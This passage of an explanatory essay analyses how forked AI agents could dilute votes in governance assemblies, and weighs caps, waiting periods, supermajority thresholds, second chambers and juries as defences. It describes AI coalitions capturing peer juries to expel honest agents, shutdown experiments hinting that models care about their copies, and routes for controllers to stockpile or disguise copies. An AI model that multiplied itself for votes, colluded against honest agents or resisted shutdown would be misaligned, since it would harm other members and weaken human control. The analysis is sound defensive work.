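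Unsolicited endorsements can merge clusters as well as frame an honest agent. Suppose two honest rivals have two endorsers each and none in common. If 17 of an attacker's accounts endorse both rivals, they share 17 of 21 endorsers and become one cluster. They could then lose votes under a cap. The merger could also reduce the number of clusters in Kroehl's protocol from four to three and make the test fail.

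The attacker can gain more weight by drawing honest members into a cluster with its own copies. Suppose again that ten of the 20 copies pass as unrelated members. The attacker links the other ten to nine honest members. These 19 voters have to share 10% of the weight, so each gets about 0.5%. The ten copies outside the cluster and the ten remaining honest members get 4.5% each. The attacker now holds a majority, with 50.3% of all weight, compared with the 41% it would hold if it had not linked any honest members to its copies.

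### Remedies, appeals and control of the threshold

Requiring every pair within a cluster to pass the threshold would prevent long chains, but it would also make it easier to split copies of one agent across clusters. If the 11 operators in the chain were such copies, indirect links would put them all in one cluster, while the stricter rule would allow at most two per cluster and so create at least six clusters. With six clusters and a 10% cap on each, the copies' maximum combined share would rise from 10% to 60%. The assembly has to decide whether it is worse to group independent operators together or to let copies split up.

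Better evidence can reduce both errors. The assembly could cut weight based only on links that participants create themselves, such as a shared operator credential, a declared fork or an endorsement that the recipient accepted, and use resemblance only to decide whom to investigate. This would make it harder for an attacker to frame others, but the attacker's own copies could also refuse endorsements that might link them.

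The assembly can also apply separate caps to different kinds of cluster. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* recommends that those who approve a decision have a mix of operators, software and legal jurisdictions, and that they rotate regularly. An attacker would have to fake independence in each respect. Like a limit based on lineage, a cap on agents that share a model suits factual questions better than conflicts of interest.

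The assembly can check whether a disputed link affects the result before ruling on it. It could count the votes at several thresholds, such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and with and without each disputed link. If the motion passes every time, the assembly can announce the result and settle the dispute later.

When the link does matter, members need a way to appeal before the result becomes final. FTSE Russell hears appeals from companies affected by its decisions and from groups of at least ten index users from different organisations. For most of its capped indices, it calculates the caps from prices on the second Friday of the review month and applies them after trading closes on the third Friday. An assembly could similarly publish its clusters a week before a vote, hear appeals and then freeze the list. The assembly would need some power to reopen the list, or controllers would wait until after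 the freeze to buy or take over agents.

The other members should not decide these appeals, because they benefit when the assembly cuts a cluster. Capping the 20 copies raises every other member's share from 2.6% to 4.7%, so they would have as much incentive to uphold a false accusation as a true one. A panel of non-voters would be safer, and it could ask the accused for evidence of separate owners rather than proof that no secret connection exists.

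Whoever sets Y and the threshold for links has similar power. A majority could define "linked" so that it covers its opponents. It is therefore safer to set both numbers before anyone knows which motions they will affect, require a large majority to change them, and delay when any change takes effect.

In Kroehl's protocol, anyone can recompute the result from published data, so MolTrust can't secretly misapply its rules. But MolTrust chose the thresholds, the filter against false identities and the weights. Its registry also protects the scores of five founding agents, so whoever steals one of their keys gets a highly trusted identity until the registry revokes it.

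Recomputation also works only if everyone uses the same rule. Kroehl's papers set the threshold for links at 0.8, but a passage in version 0.9 of MolTrust's specification sets it at 0.7. Two operators with an overlap of 0.75 would therefore be in the same cluster under the specification but not under the papers. MolTrust's *Publications* lists a newer version of the specification from October 2026.

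### Legal rules that combine holdings

Lawmakers have long had to stop people from avoiding limits by acting through several organizations. Under the US Federal Election Campaign Act, political committees set up, financed, maintained or controlled by the same company, union or person share one contribution limit. A committee that supports several candidates can usually give each up to $5,000 per election. Without the shared limit, a company with 20 committees could give a candidate $100,000 per election.

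The Federal Election Commission decides whether committees are affiliated by considering whether one organisation can direct another or choose its officers, whether they share officers, whether one helped to create the other, and whether their patterns of contributions are similar. An assembly of agents would look for much the same evidence of control, lineage and behaviour. But the commission weighs the evidence as a whole and, unlike a registry with access only to public data, it can demand documents and seek penalties.

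Donors have still found ways around the limits. Some have illegally reimbursed employees or friends who gave in their own names, which resembles the rented accounts on Idena. Others use legal routes such as super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Until 2019, New York State treated each limited liability company as a separate donor, so a property developer could give through dozens of them. The state then lowered the limit for these companies and began attributing their gifts to their owners.

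Company law combines the holdings of shareholders who act in concert. In the United States, investors who agree to buy, hold, vote or sell a company's shares together count as one investor and must disclose their stake once it exceeds 5% of a class of voting shares. Under the UK's Takeover Code, a group that acquires 30% of a company's voting rights must normally make an offer for the rest of its shares. Neither rule caps votes, but some companies do. Nestlé's articles of association, for example, do not let any shareholder register more than 5% of the company's share capital with voting rights. The articles treat linked companies, and people who act together to get around the limit, as one shareholder.

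These rules are hard to enforce if investors buy shares in parallel and avoid explicit agreements. Even proof of an agreement may come too late. In 2008, a US federal judge found that two investment funds had formed an undisclosed group while building up stakes in the railway company CSX, but did not bar them from voting their shares. An appeals court later asked for more detailed findings on whether the funds had formed a group.

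Forks could coordinate without an agreement even more easily than investment funds can. Forks with the same instructions can predict one another's votes, so they don't need to exchange messages. A rule that covers only voters with an agreement would leave them out, but one based on common control would still cover forks with the same controller.

### Measuring concentration with voting-bloc entropy

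An assembly also needs to know how concentrated its voting weight is, both before it sets a cap and afterwards. Counting accounts is misleading, because a member that splits its tokens over many wallets makes ownership look more widely spread. Fábrega and colleagues propose a measure called voting-bloc entropy. It groups voters whose interests agree across a set of decisions into blocs, and then measures how evenly the tokens are spread over the blocs. One version, min-entropy, depends only on the largest bloc:

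−log₂(share of the largest bloc)

The result is in bits. It is 0 if one bloc holds everything and rises by 1 each time the largest bloc's share halves.

| State of the assembly | Largest bloc | Min-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fork | 5% | 4.3 |
| After the fork, counting each copy separately | 2.6% | 5.3 |
| After the fork, counting the copies as one bloc | 51.3% | 1.0 |
| After capping that bloc at 10% | 10% | 3.3 |

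Counting agents by bloc reveals that the fork was a takeover, although it looks like an improvement when they are counted separately. Fábrega and colleagues prove that min-entropy over blocs does not change when a holder divides its tokens among new accounts with the same interests. This protects the measurement from Sybil attacks only if the blocs are identified correctly. If the copies passed as five clusters, the assembly would still calculate a min-entropy of 3.3 bits after applying its cap, although one controller held half the votes and the true figure was 1 bit.

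Nobody can observe interests directly, so Fábrega and colleagues estimate them from voting records. They studied 34 DAOs, used standard software to divide each one's voters into three blocs, and repeated the calculation for successive sets of ten proposals. Optimism, a blockchain network, averaged 0.99 bits, meaning its largest bloc held about half the tokens. Aave, a lending service, averaged 0.54 bits, meaning its largest bloc held about 69%. Voting power looks much less concentrated under the usual measure, which counts how many of the largest accounts it takes to form a majority. That number was 20 for Optimism and nine for Aave.

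The largest bloc in these figures isn't necessarily under one party's control, because the method also groups holders who rarely vote, and in many DAOs they own most of the tokens. The method also limits the score by using three blocs, meant to match votes for, votes against and abstentions. The largest of three blocs must hold at least a third of the tokens, so min-entropy can't exceed 1.58 bits, even for an assembly of 20 fully independent members, whose true value is 4.3 bits.

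Fábrega and colleagues tested the measure on Uniswap, a DAO that holds a preliminary vote before its binding vote. They expected more agreement, and therefore lower min-entropy, in the binding vote, because members can revise a proposal after the preliminary one. Min-entropy was 0.66 bits in the binding vote, compared with 0.78 in the preliminary vote, which supports using the measure to detect agreement. But an assembly should not use these blocs to decide whose votes to cap, because members who improve a proposal until most people support it would look more concentrated.

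Fábrega and colleagues suggest giving popular proposals less weight in the calculation, and caution against using the scores to compare DAOs directly. The scores are more useful for tracking one DAO over time. If entropy drops suddenly, the assembly could check whether new agents have joined, someone has bought votes, or members simply agree.

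## Waiting periods for new agents and when a fork counts as separate

If a member forks on the morning of a vote, the assembly has no time to work out which cluster the new agents belong to. A maturity period, the time a new participant must wait before its vote counts in full, prevents this problem, but it works less well against an attacker who plans ahead.

### Forms of delay

The simplest delay is to allow only agents that registered before the assembly announced a vote to take part. Token systems can do the same with a snapshot, a record of every wallet's balance at a set moment. Gersbach and colleagues suggest taking it before the announcement. Wallets opened afterwards then have no votes, and nobody can gain votes by buying tokens once the subject is known.

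Many large DAOs take the snapshot of token balances after a proposal is submitted. Bennett and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which someone submits a proposal, a delay follows, and the software then records balances. Anyone who reads the proposal can use the delay to buy tokens or spread them over more wallets. An earlier snapshot would stop these readers, but not the proposal's author, who can fill the wallets before submitting it.

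According to Gersbach and colleagues, Project Catalyst, a funding programme on the Cardano blockchain, reveals its exact voting and counting rules only after wallet registration closes. An attacker therefore has to split its tokens without knowing whether splitting will help. But honest members also have to register without knowing the rules, and the secrecy offers little protection if the rules stay much the same from round to round.

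A system can also require members to hold their tokens for a minimum time, or let a newcomer's vote grow gradually:

weight = min(1, t/T)

Here t is the number of days since the agent joined and T is the maturity period in days. If T is 30, an agent has a third of a vote after 10 days and a full vote after 30. Other systems use tiers, in which an agent gains weight by doing work that others review.

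### Why newcomers face distrust

All these rules treat honest newcomers worse than established members. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows why a community may have little choice but to do this if its members can change their names for free.

In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. In every round, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of new ones join. Each player can see the past behaviour under their opponent's name.

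When names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, but if new names are free, a player can cheat, collect the extra point and return as a newcomer. The players could deter this by all agreeing to cheat forever after anyone's first offence, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for good.

A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers pay dues. They cooperate with established players, who cheat them with probability q. Starting again under a new name has to cost at least the point that cheating gains. In a large population with few mistakes, the lowest q that achieves this is

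q = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)]

If a tenth of the players are new in each round, q is about 58%. On average, a newcomer then loses 0.05 points in its first round, while an established player gains 1.06. Honest newcomers lose as much as returning cheats because nobody can tell them apart. The average payoff across all players falls by α/(2 − α), or 5.3% in this case. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large population with occasional mistakes.

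Entry fees would let players trust newcomers, but could keep poorer people out. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, money matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to rich ones, so a fee that costs a rich player just over one point would cost a poor player more than 100. A poor player can expect only 10 points from an entire stay. Friedman and Resnick propose instead that an intermediary give each person a single, irreplaceable pseudonym for each community, an early version of a personhood credential.

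The model explains distrust of newcomers better than it explains how to limit copies. Its players use one name at a time, and the dues stop them from discarding a name with a bad record. But an attacker who wants extra votes keeps all its names and pays the dues once for each.

### Earned tiers in *Deliberative Curation*

*Deliberative Curation* sets the waiting period for new agents in interactions instead of days. An agent starts in the bottom tier with a fixed minimum voting weight, w_min. It can't review other agents' contributions, and its own get extra scrutiny. After a set number of interactions, an agent with a good enough record gains standard weight and the right to review. Agents with the best records can also dispute material that the system has already accepted.

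The record is a score between 0 and 1. Ignoring the gradual fading of old results, it is

(1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

so a newcomer starts at 0.5, and an agent with eight successes and no failures has 0.9. Successes include contributions that reviewers accept and votes that match the final decision.

The paper's lemma on Sybil attacks bounds the influence an attacker gains from m new identities at about m × w_min until those identities earn promotion or outside trust. If w_min is a hundredth of a full vote, 20 new copies add at most about a fifth of a vote.

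The paper acknowledges that this protection fails when m is large, which can easily happen when agents cost almost nothing to create. It calls the time spent in the bottom tier "a weak barrier for patient adversaries" and recommends adding rate limits on identity creation, registration costs for operators and behavioural detection.

Another weakness of promotion is that it tests competence but provides little evidence of independence. Twenty forks of a capable agent could all do good work and earn 20 full votes without deceiving any reviewer. According to the paper, agents can take part in many topics with few resources and so rise through the tiers much faster than people. This helps honest newcomers, but it helps a controller with spare computing power even more. An idle agent also keeps its score, because its successes and failures fade at the same rate. A controller can therefore build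 good records for 20 agents and leave them idle until an important vote.

In the paper's simulation, weighting votes by reputation raised the share of accepted items that were good by 3.2 percentage points when 40% of agents were honest and by 6.9 points when 25% were. The results support using records to tell good reviewers from bad ones, but each run used the same 100 agents throughout, so the simulation didn't test a large influx of new identities.

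### Stockpiled identities

A waiting period gives no lasting bound on dilution by itself. If an attacker creates r agents a day and each must wait T days, then after day T the number of mature agents on day t is

r(t − T)

This number grows without limit, and a longer wait only delays when the growth starts. Suppose one member of the assembly creates a copy every day, each copy waits 30 days for a full vote, and nobody else joins.

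| Day | Mature copies | Share of the member and its copies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 5% |
| 40 | 10 | 36.7% |
| 49 | 19 | 51.3% |
| 120 | 90 | 82.7% |
| 365 | 335 | 94.6% |

With a one-year wait, the attacker would reach 51.3% on day 384 instead of day 49. Gradual weights delay the attacker less than a strict wait of the same length. Under min(1, t/T), the copies have about r(t − T/2) votes after day T, the same as under a strict wait half as long. The attacker in the example would then reach 51.3% on about day 34.

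An attacker can also create all its copies at once, since a thousand agents that register on the same day all mature on the same day. A person who had to attend weekly meetings for a year to earn a vote could not easily do so under 20 names, but agents can wait in parallel. They don't even have to run, because a registered key stored in a file ages as fast as an active agent. If the assembly requires activity, a simple program can start each copy for a minute a week.

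Requiring a refundable deposit during the wait adds little. At 5% annual interest, locking up $1,000 for 30 days costs about $4.

A delay helps mainly by giving the assembly time to react. If 1,000 agents suddenly join the queue, members can investigate before any of them can vote. The 31-day delay in Kroehl's protocol similarly leaves time for a veto. An attacker can avoid attention by adding a few agents a week, so the assembly should examine all arrivals over many months together instead of checking each day's separately.

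### Rate limits, quotas and upkeep

An assembly could admit only one new agent a day, regardless of who creates it. This slows a Sybil attack but gives the attacker a reason to flood the assembly with applications. If the attacker submitted 99 of every 100 applications and the assembly chose at random, the assembly would admit an honest newcomer only about once every 100 days.

Limiting how often each lineage can fork is fairer to unrelated newcomers. With one fork a month, an attacker would need 19 months to create 19 copies, plus the waiting period for the last one, but the total number of copies would still be unlimited. A quota of three voting members per lineage would limit the forking member's family to 3/22 of the votes, or 13.6%, as long as the 19 others remain. But a quota depends on accurate lineage records. A controller that passed off its agents as four unrelated lineages could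 have 12 of 31 votes, or 39%.

Upkeep costs can limit a stockpile of agents even when their lineage is unknown. If every voting or waiting agent must pay u dollars a day and an attacker can spend B dollars a day, the attacker can maintain at most B/u agents. A one-off fee doesn't limit the stockpile this way, because the attacker can spend the same daily budget on new agents and keep all the old ones.

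Upkeep also makes the waiting period more useful. At $1 a day with a 30-day wait, each copy costs $30 before it can vote. Nineteen copies cost $570 by then and $19 a day afterwards, so keeping them ready for a vote that may be a year away is expensive. But as with other fees, richer attackers can afford more agents, and honest members with little money may have to leave.

### Seniority after a fork

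If voting weight depends on an agent's age, the assembly must also decide how old a new fork is. In the table, a member that joined 600 days ago forks into 20 copies, counting the original. Agents have no vote until they reach 30 days of seniority, when they get a full vote.

| Rule for seniority | Votes on the day of the fork | Votes 30 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy inherits all 600 days | 20 | 20 |
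| The copies divide the 600 days | 20 | 20 |
| New copies start from zero | 1 | 20 |

If copies inherit their parent's age, the waiting period is useless, because a controller can wait for one agent to qualify and then fork it the night before a vote. Old agents also become valuable to buy or steal, since each can immediately produce any number of copies with full voting rights.

Dividing the parent's age among its copies still lets an old agent multiply its votes, because age beyond the required 30 days adds nothing to a single agent's vote but can qualify its copies. In the example, each copy gets 600/20 = 30 days, exactly enough for a full vote. The assembly can prevent this by dividing the parent's vote instead of its age, provided that the copies' shares don't each grow back to a full vote later. It should also require the parent to sign any declaration of a fork. Otherwise, someone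 could copy a rival's agent without permission and register the copy as its fork to take half its weight.

If new copies start the waiting period from zero, the controller gains no extra votes on the day of the fork. But the copies can all wait at the same time, so the controller only has to fork a month earlier. This rule can also hurt honest members, because an agent that moves to another computer or restarts from a backup may look like a new copy, and its owner could lose a vote for doing maintenance.

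Starting from zero also lets an agent escape a bad record by forking and retiring the original, the problem that Friedman and Resnick describe. The assembly can avoid this by making forks earn trust again but keep any penalties. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests that related copies could share rights and responsibilities, including a reputation. The justification is that people remain responsible for what they did years ago, and two copies of an AI may be more alike than a person and their younger self.

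### When a fork has a claim to its own vote

If agents vote only on behalf of their controllers, a fork needs no vote of its own. The question is harder if the fork has interests that matter for its own sake. Bostrom and Shulman say it isn't obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to any degree, so the dispute is mainly about what to do if some AI systems are, or become, what they call digital minds.

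Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that digital minds could reproduce quickly and exactly, and might outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. Under ordinary democratic principles, digital minds would then control the government, including taxes and property law. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves at will, countries would change their constitutions so that elections did not depend on who could afford the most duplicates. For example, people who made duplicates might have to share their own vote with them. If that would be acceptable for humans, they argue, a similar rule may be acceptable for digital minds.

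The main objection to making copies share one vote is that it disenfranchises real individuals. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an ordinary human adult's, who has no say over the rules she lives under, and argues that this plausibly wrongs her. If someone made 19 copies of Emma and all 20 had to share one vote, she would have a twentieth of a vote because of a decision she may have had no part in.

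*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes the harder case of a being that can split into a thousand copies and merge again. If every copy gets a vote, the being can split whenever it wants to win an election. But suppose 200 of the copies want to go on living separately. If all the copies share one vote, these 200 have almost no representation unless they merge with the others, which might be like dying for them. A waiting period would exclude copies that exist only for an election, but it would not settle how much representation the 200 should have after it ends.

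*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examined legal clauses that AI agents drafted over 40 sessions. Some of the clauses require an agent's consent before anyone merges it with another identity or splits it. This is weak evidence of what the agents want, because models learn from human writing about rights, and the paper traces these clauses to human precedents.

A fork could count as separate after a set time, say 30 days. This is easy to check, but it lets a controller stockpile forks. It could also exclude many digital minds for life. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure for frequent replacement of such minds, so some might be mentally mature from the start but exist for only a few days. If the assembly counts days of experience, a controller can shorten the wait by buying faster hardware, since a mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human's gets through 30 days of experience in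 43 minutes. Counting calendar days avoids this but ignores how much has happened to the fork.

The assembly could instead test divergence by comparing the copies' memories, aims and decisions. This comes closer to what matters, because a fork with a year of its own experiences may have its own plans and relationships. But a controller can fake divergence, just as it can to escape a similarity discount. The test also requires copies to differ in ways that human voters don't have to, since identical twins who agree about everything still have two votes. Defenders of the test can reply that copies, unlike adult twins, can be produced by the thousand just before an election.

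*How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests judging whether copies are separate agents by what they want. If each wants its own survival or success, they are separate, because one copy's success doesn't help another. If they all want the same outcome in the world, there is a better case for treating them as parts of one agent. The paper cites shutdown experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, as a sign that at least some models care about their copies. But shared goals are a doubtful reason to merge votes, since people who support the same cause don't have to share a vote. Agents could also claim selfish goals to get more votes.

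Supporters of a shared vote can answer the charge of disenfranchisement by saying that once the forking member has 20 votes, the assembly's other members can no longer affect any majority decision. Bostrom and Shulman add that beings with equal moral status need not have equal political power. They suggest that copies made by illegal mass replication might have less power, to discourage people from making them. One objection is that this rule punishes the copies for a crime of which they are the victims. But giving them full votes would reward whoever made them, especially if that person also designed their opinions.

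Regulating the creation of copies would avoid some of this unfairness, because every lawful copy could then have a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom mention requiring creators to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or issuing a limited number of permits. Such limits would restrict a freedom that humans value highly, and enforcing them would be intrusive because, as Bostrom and Shulman accept, society would need to be able to monitor privately owned computers.

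Copies could have other protections without a full vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans, though it warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over. One commenter in *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among copied minds, argues that equal votes are separate from more valuable kinds of equality, such as equal opportunity. But a group without votes depends on others to preserve its rights. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar arguments for privilege to justify oppressing other humans.

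An assembly could reduce the conflict by deciding on new seats before anyone forks. A member that wanted an independent fork would apply for a seat, and any copies it made without one would share its vote. If the number of seats grew by at most 5% a year, a single lineage that won every new seat would still need about 13 years to reach half the votes. However, copies without a seat might wait years for a full vote, and short-lived copies might never get one.

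## Thresholds, second chambers and juries that tolerate some duplicates

Waiting periods and limits on new seats slow copies down, but some will still get votes. An assembly can prepare by choosing a decision rule that works as long as not too many voters are false.

### The Sybil-resilient supermajority

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, propose such a rule for votes on whether to change the status quo. They want it to guarantee both safety and liveness. Safety means a change passes only if more than half of the genuine voters support it. Liveness means genuine voters can still make a change even if all the false voters vote against it.

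Let σ be the share of voters who are false, and suppose everyone votes. The worst case for safety is that all the false voters support the change. They supply σ of the votes, and half of the genuine voters would supply (1 − σ)/2. To be safe, a change must therefore win more than

σ + (1 − σ)/2 = (1 + σ)/2

of all votes. With any lower threshold, the false voters could force a change through with the help of slightly less than half of the genuine ones.

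The worst case for liveness is that all the false voters oppose the change. The genuine voters then have only 1 − σ of the votes, so they can pass it only if

1 − σ > (1 + σ)/2

which is true only when σ is below one third.

If σ is 20%, the threshold is 60%. The assembly reaches this σ with 20 genuine votes, including the forking member's own, and five surplus copies. A change then needs at least 16 of the 25 votes. If the copies support the change, it needs 11 genuine votes, a majority of the 20. If they oppose it, it needs 16 genuine votes.

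| Surplus copies | σ | Threshold | Votes needed | Can the 20 genuine votes pass a change alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 11 | Yes |
| 2 | 9.1% | 54.5% | 13 | Yes |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 16 | Yes |
| 9 | 31.0% | 65.5% | 20 | Only if unanimous |
| 10 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 21 | No |
| 19 | 48.7% | 74.4% | 30 | No |

The forking member will probably vote with its copies, so in practice the assembly can tolerate only eight of them.

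With 19 surplus copies among 39 voters, no threshold can both stop the copies from forcing a change and ensure that the genuine voters can make one. Suppose 20 votes favour a motion and 19 oppose it. The 20 could be all the genuine votes, or they could be the forking member and its copies, with every other member opposed. The count is the same in both cases, so a rule must give the same result. If it passes the motion, the copies can force a change. If it rejects the motion, the copies can block a change that every genuine voter supports. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of argument to prove that no voting rule can give both guarantees once σ reaches one third.

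Conitzer's false-name-proof rules required a coin toss whenever voters disagreed. The supermajority rule avoids this by favouring the status quo and assuming a limit on the number of false votes. But extra votes can still affect the result. If 12 of the 20 genuine votes favour a change, whether it passes depends on how the five copies vote.

Another way to apply the rule is to add one virtual vote for the status quo per false voter and then use a simple majority. Meir and colleagues show that virtual votes also work when members choose a number, such as a membership fee, by taking the median (the middle value) of their votes. Suppose the fee is $10, and eleven genuine members vote to keep it, five vote for $20 and four vote for $50. Their median is $10. Five false voters who vote for $100 would raise the median to $20, and adding five virtual votes for $10 brings it back to $10.

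### When genuine voters stay away

The 60% threshold is safe only if every genuine voter takes part. If 10 of the 20 genuine voters stay away and all five copies vote, 10 of the 15 votes cast are enough to pass a change, so the copies need only five genuine supporters.

Let μ be the share of the whole electorate that is genuine but does not vote. Meir and colleagues prove that if the absent voters could have any opinions, a rule can give both guarantees only when

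3σ + 2μ < 1

Their rule does this by adding more virtual votes as turnout falls, which has the same effect as counting every absent voter as a vote for the status quo. The assembly would always need 16 votes for a change, however many members turned up. With five surplus copies, it could therefore cope with at most four absences, and all 16 genuine voters still present would then have to agree.

The limit is less strict if voters stay away at random, because those who do vote then represent the rest. The condition becomes

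3σ + μ < 1

which means that false votes must make up less than a third of the votes cast. If 20% of the electorate is false, up to half of the genuine voters can be absent. In a finite electorate, this version of safety holds only with high probability, and 20 members are few enough for chance to matter. Absences may not be random either, since an attacker can choose to hold the vote when opponents are busy.

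Low turnout makes a small number of copies dangerous even if absences are random. Suppose only 5% of 10,000 genuine voters vote, similar to the share of tokens that vote in a typical DAO. Then 250 false voters cast a third of the votes, although they are only 2.4% of the electorate.

Meir and colleagues find that both guarantees hold up much better if absent voters delegate to the active voter whose views are closest to theirs. The assembly would still have to stop copies from posing as like-minded delegates.

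### Estimating the share of false voters

The right threshold depends on σ, the share of false voters, which the assembly cannot observe directly. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters and adding a safety margin. If 10 out of 100 sampled voters are false, the true share could plausibly be as high as 16%, so a cautious assembly would set the threshold at 58% instead of 55%.

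A larger sample reduces sampling error but does not correct mistakes in the checks. Shahaf and colleagues give the example of checking a voter's Facebook profile, which an AI agent could now easily fabricate. If the checks find half of the false voters, an estimate that 10% of voters are false means the true share is 20%. With a threshold of 55%, the false voters could then force a change with the support of about 44% of genuine voters.

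An assembly that knows how often its checks go wrong can correct for this:

σ = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the detector in the earlier example, the formula gives (2.93% − 2%)/(95% − 2%) = 1%, which is the true share. But the assembly can measure a detection rate only on false agents it knows about, and new ones may be harder to detect.

The estimate can also go out of date quickly if a member forks after the assembly draws the sample. The assembly should therefore close the electoral roll before sampling and keep it closed until the vote.

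### The advantage of the status quo

Even if the assembly knows σ exactly, the higher threshold makes change difficult. When all the false voters oppose a change, the share of genuine voters who must support it is more than

1/2 + σ/(1 − σ)

If all the false identities vote against a proposal, it needs the support of 61% of genuine voters when a tenth of the electorate is false, and 75% when a fifth is. Shahaf and colleagues consider 61% quite reasonable. At 75%, a quarter of the genuine voters can block the rest with the help of the false identities.

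When an attacker wants to keep things as they are, each copy votes against changes and also raises the number of votes needed to pass them. If the other 19 members all agree on a change, the forking member needs 18 surplus copies to block it under simple majority, with ties going to the status quo, but only 9 under the supermajority rule.

*Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) argues for giving the status quo a special role. When people vote on a single proposal, they can keep things as they are by voting no. If a ballot lists several proposals and omits the status quo, whoever wrote the ballot has taken that choice away. The paper cites an example with nine voters in which one proposal wins with four first choices, although the other five voters would prefer no change.

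This is a good argument for keeping the status quo on the ballot and requiring any winner to beat it, but not for requiring 60% of the votes to do so. Whether to require 60% depends on whether adopting a bad change is worse than blocking a good one. Adopting a bad change is probably worse when the assembly is about to pay out its treasury, because it may never recover the money, but probably not when it needs to repair a security flaw, which attackers could exploit while copies block the repair.

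The assembly also has to choose its defaults carefully. If grants continue until members vote to cancel them, a controller can use its copies to vote against cancelling a grant it already has. It loses this advantage if grants expire after a year, because it then needs a supermajority to renew the grant.

### Two chambers

An assembly can also require approval from two electorates that an attacker would have to capture in different ways. Bennett and colleagues conclude that concave rules such as quadratic voting, which attackers can defeat by splitting tokens, should be used only within larger designs of this kind. Optimism has tried a version with a Token House, where votes depend on tokens, and a Citizens' House, where each member has one vote.

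Suppose one chamber gives one vote per token and the other gives one vote to each person with a proof-of-personhood credential. Forking an agent adds no votes in either chamber, because the copies have to share their owner's tokens and credential. To capture both chambers, an attacker would have to buy tokens and also rent credentials.

Bennett and colleagues mention two attacks from 2023 that show where a second chamber might help. In one, an attacker tried to take over Indexed Finance, a DAO that managed cryptocurrency index funds, by buying its tokens, and the DAO destroyed its own treasury in defence. A chamber of verified people could have rejected the attacker's proposals. In the other, an attacker copied a proposal at Tornado Cash, a service that conceals where payments come from, and hid harmful code in the copy. A second chamber would have helped there only if its members had noticed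 the code.

Two chambers protect much better against forced changes than against obstruction. Suppose capturing the token chamber costs $1 million, and the other chamber has 20 verified people. If that second chamber admits outsiders, a member can rent enough of their credentials to win a majority there for $266 at Idena's rates. Forcing a change then costs $1,000,266, but blocking every change costs only $266.

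The costs of capturing each chamber add up only if the chambers are independent. If most people in both chambers vote through agents from the same company, an attacker who takes over that company's systems could capture both at once. The chambers may also make the same mistakes if their agents use the same model.

### Quorums of verified people

A quorum of verified people is simpler to add to an existing vote, but its effect depends on whether it counts participants or supporters.

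Suppose the assembly has 20 verified people, one for each original member, and the forking member casts 20 votes with a single credential. If at least ten verified people must take part, 11 opponents who turn up help to meet the quorum and then lose by 20 votes to 11. If they had all stayed at home, the quorum would not have been met. This quorum mainly prevents an attacker from winning a vote that hardly anyone else knows about.

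If at least 11 verified people must vote in favour, the copies cannot pass a motion by themselves. The forking member has to persuade ten other people or obtain their credentials. However, it can still use its copies to defeat other members' motions in the overall count.

| Rule | What it stops | What an attacker needs to force a change | What an attacker needs to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority of (1 + σ)/2 | Copies up to the estimated share | More copies than the estimate allows for, or the support of most genuine voters | A third of the votes, or fewer with genuine allies |
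| Token chamber and people's chamber | Forking, and capture of one chamber | A majority in both chambers | Half the votes in either chamber |
| Minimum number of verified participants | Votes that few people notice | A majority of votes once enough people take part | Half the votes, or enough people who stay away |
| Minimum number of verified supporters | Copies without credentials | Enough credentials and a majority of votes | Half the votes, or too few verified supporters |

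Requiring a minimum number of supporters can stop an assembly with low turnout from passing anything. If only 5% of verified people vote, a motion that needs support from half of all verified people cannot pass. The assembly could instead delay each decision for a week and let verified people veto it during that time. They would then have to act only when something looked wrong, but somebody would have to check every decision.

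### Juries of AI agents

Groups often leave individual disputes, such as whether to expel a member for cheating, to a small jury. Google DeepMind tested this with AI agents in *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, a paper posted on 4 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*, the researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions. In these simulations, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean 4, a language that lets software check proofs. Most agents ran on two Gemini 4 models.

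When the agents had no means of enforcement, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent, and the fraudulent proofs accumulated in the shared library. When the agents could review one another's work and impose sanctions, they retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender in the runs tested, without punishing any honest agents. Nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another. In DeepMind's September study, by contrast, agents objected to cheating but the exploit still spread.

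The system failed when a dishonest coalition made up about half of the agents. The coalition captured juries of the agents' peers and used them to expel honest agents. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted capture better. The setting suited juries well because software could check whether a proof was valid. Jurors deciding whether two agents share a controller have no such test, so honest jurors would make more mistakes.

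Simple arithmetic explains why peer juries are vulnerable. If an assembly draws a jury of n seats at random from a large electorate, and a bloc makes up a share s of that electorate, the chance that the bloc gets exactly k seats is

C(n, k) × sᵏ × (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k seats out of n. Adding this up for every k above n/2 gives the chance that the bloc has a majority.

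| Bloc's share of the electorate | Majority on a jury of 5 | Majority on a jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
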